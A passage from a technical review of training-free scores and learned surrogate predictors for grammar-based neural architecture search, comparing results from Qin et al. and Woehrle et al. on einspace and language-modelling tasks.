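In *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces*, Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of performance predictor for grammar-based search spaces. One combines training-free scores with the GRAF graph features, and the other is a fine-tuned language model.

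Both kinds of predictor estimated performance well, including on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Qin and colleagues used them to discard bad architectures during searches on new datasets, which made the searches much faster and produced better final networks. This is the most encouraging result for open-ended spaces, because a user with a new task may not need to train a new collection of networks first.

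These results are weaker evidence for the scores themselves. In the search experiments, which used three random seeds, Qin and colleagues got the best results from a predictor based on BERT, not from the one that uses the scores. That predictor also uses GRAF, and on einspace a simple operation count could already predict a lot. Checking whether a network has any linear layer would reject about half of the random samples, and the check works equally well on every dataset. Showing that the scores add something would require comparing networks of similar size that all have linear layers.

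Woehrle and colleagues' search trains each of 1,000 candidates for about a quarter of the usual number of steps instead of relying on training-free scores. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the networks found from scratch had a mean perplexity of 6.11, compared with 6.14 for a GPT-2-style transformer (lower is better). On a harder collection of children's stories they did much worse, at 18.4 compared with the transformer's 9.0.

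The results also varied between searches. On six artificial sequence tasks in their standard setting, three separate searches produced networks with mean accuracies of 84%, 66% and 65%. A good training-free filter could let such a search consider far more candidates, but the search would probably exploit the filter's weaknesses. Early versions of the sampler had bugs that let some networks see future tokens, and the evolutionary search found and exploited them every time.

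Nobody appears to have tested layer-length stability directly on a grammar-based space. The gradient norm is a standard score and could be an input to a combined predictor, but the main findings of Schrodi and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues don't establish how well it works alone. The most useful place to test both would be the roughly one in six random einspace networks that have linear layers but no normalisation, because the theory makes its clearest predictions there.
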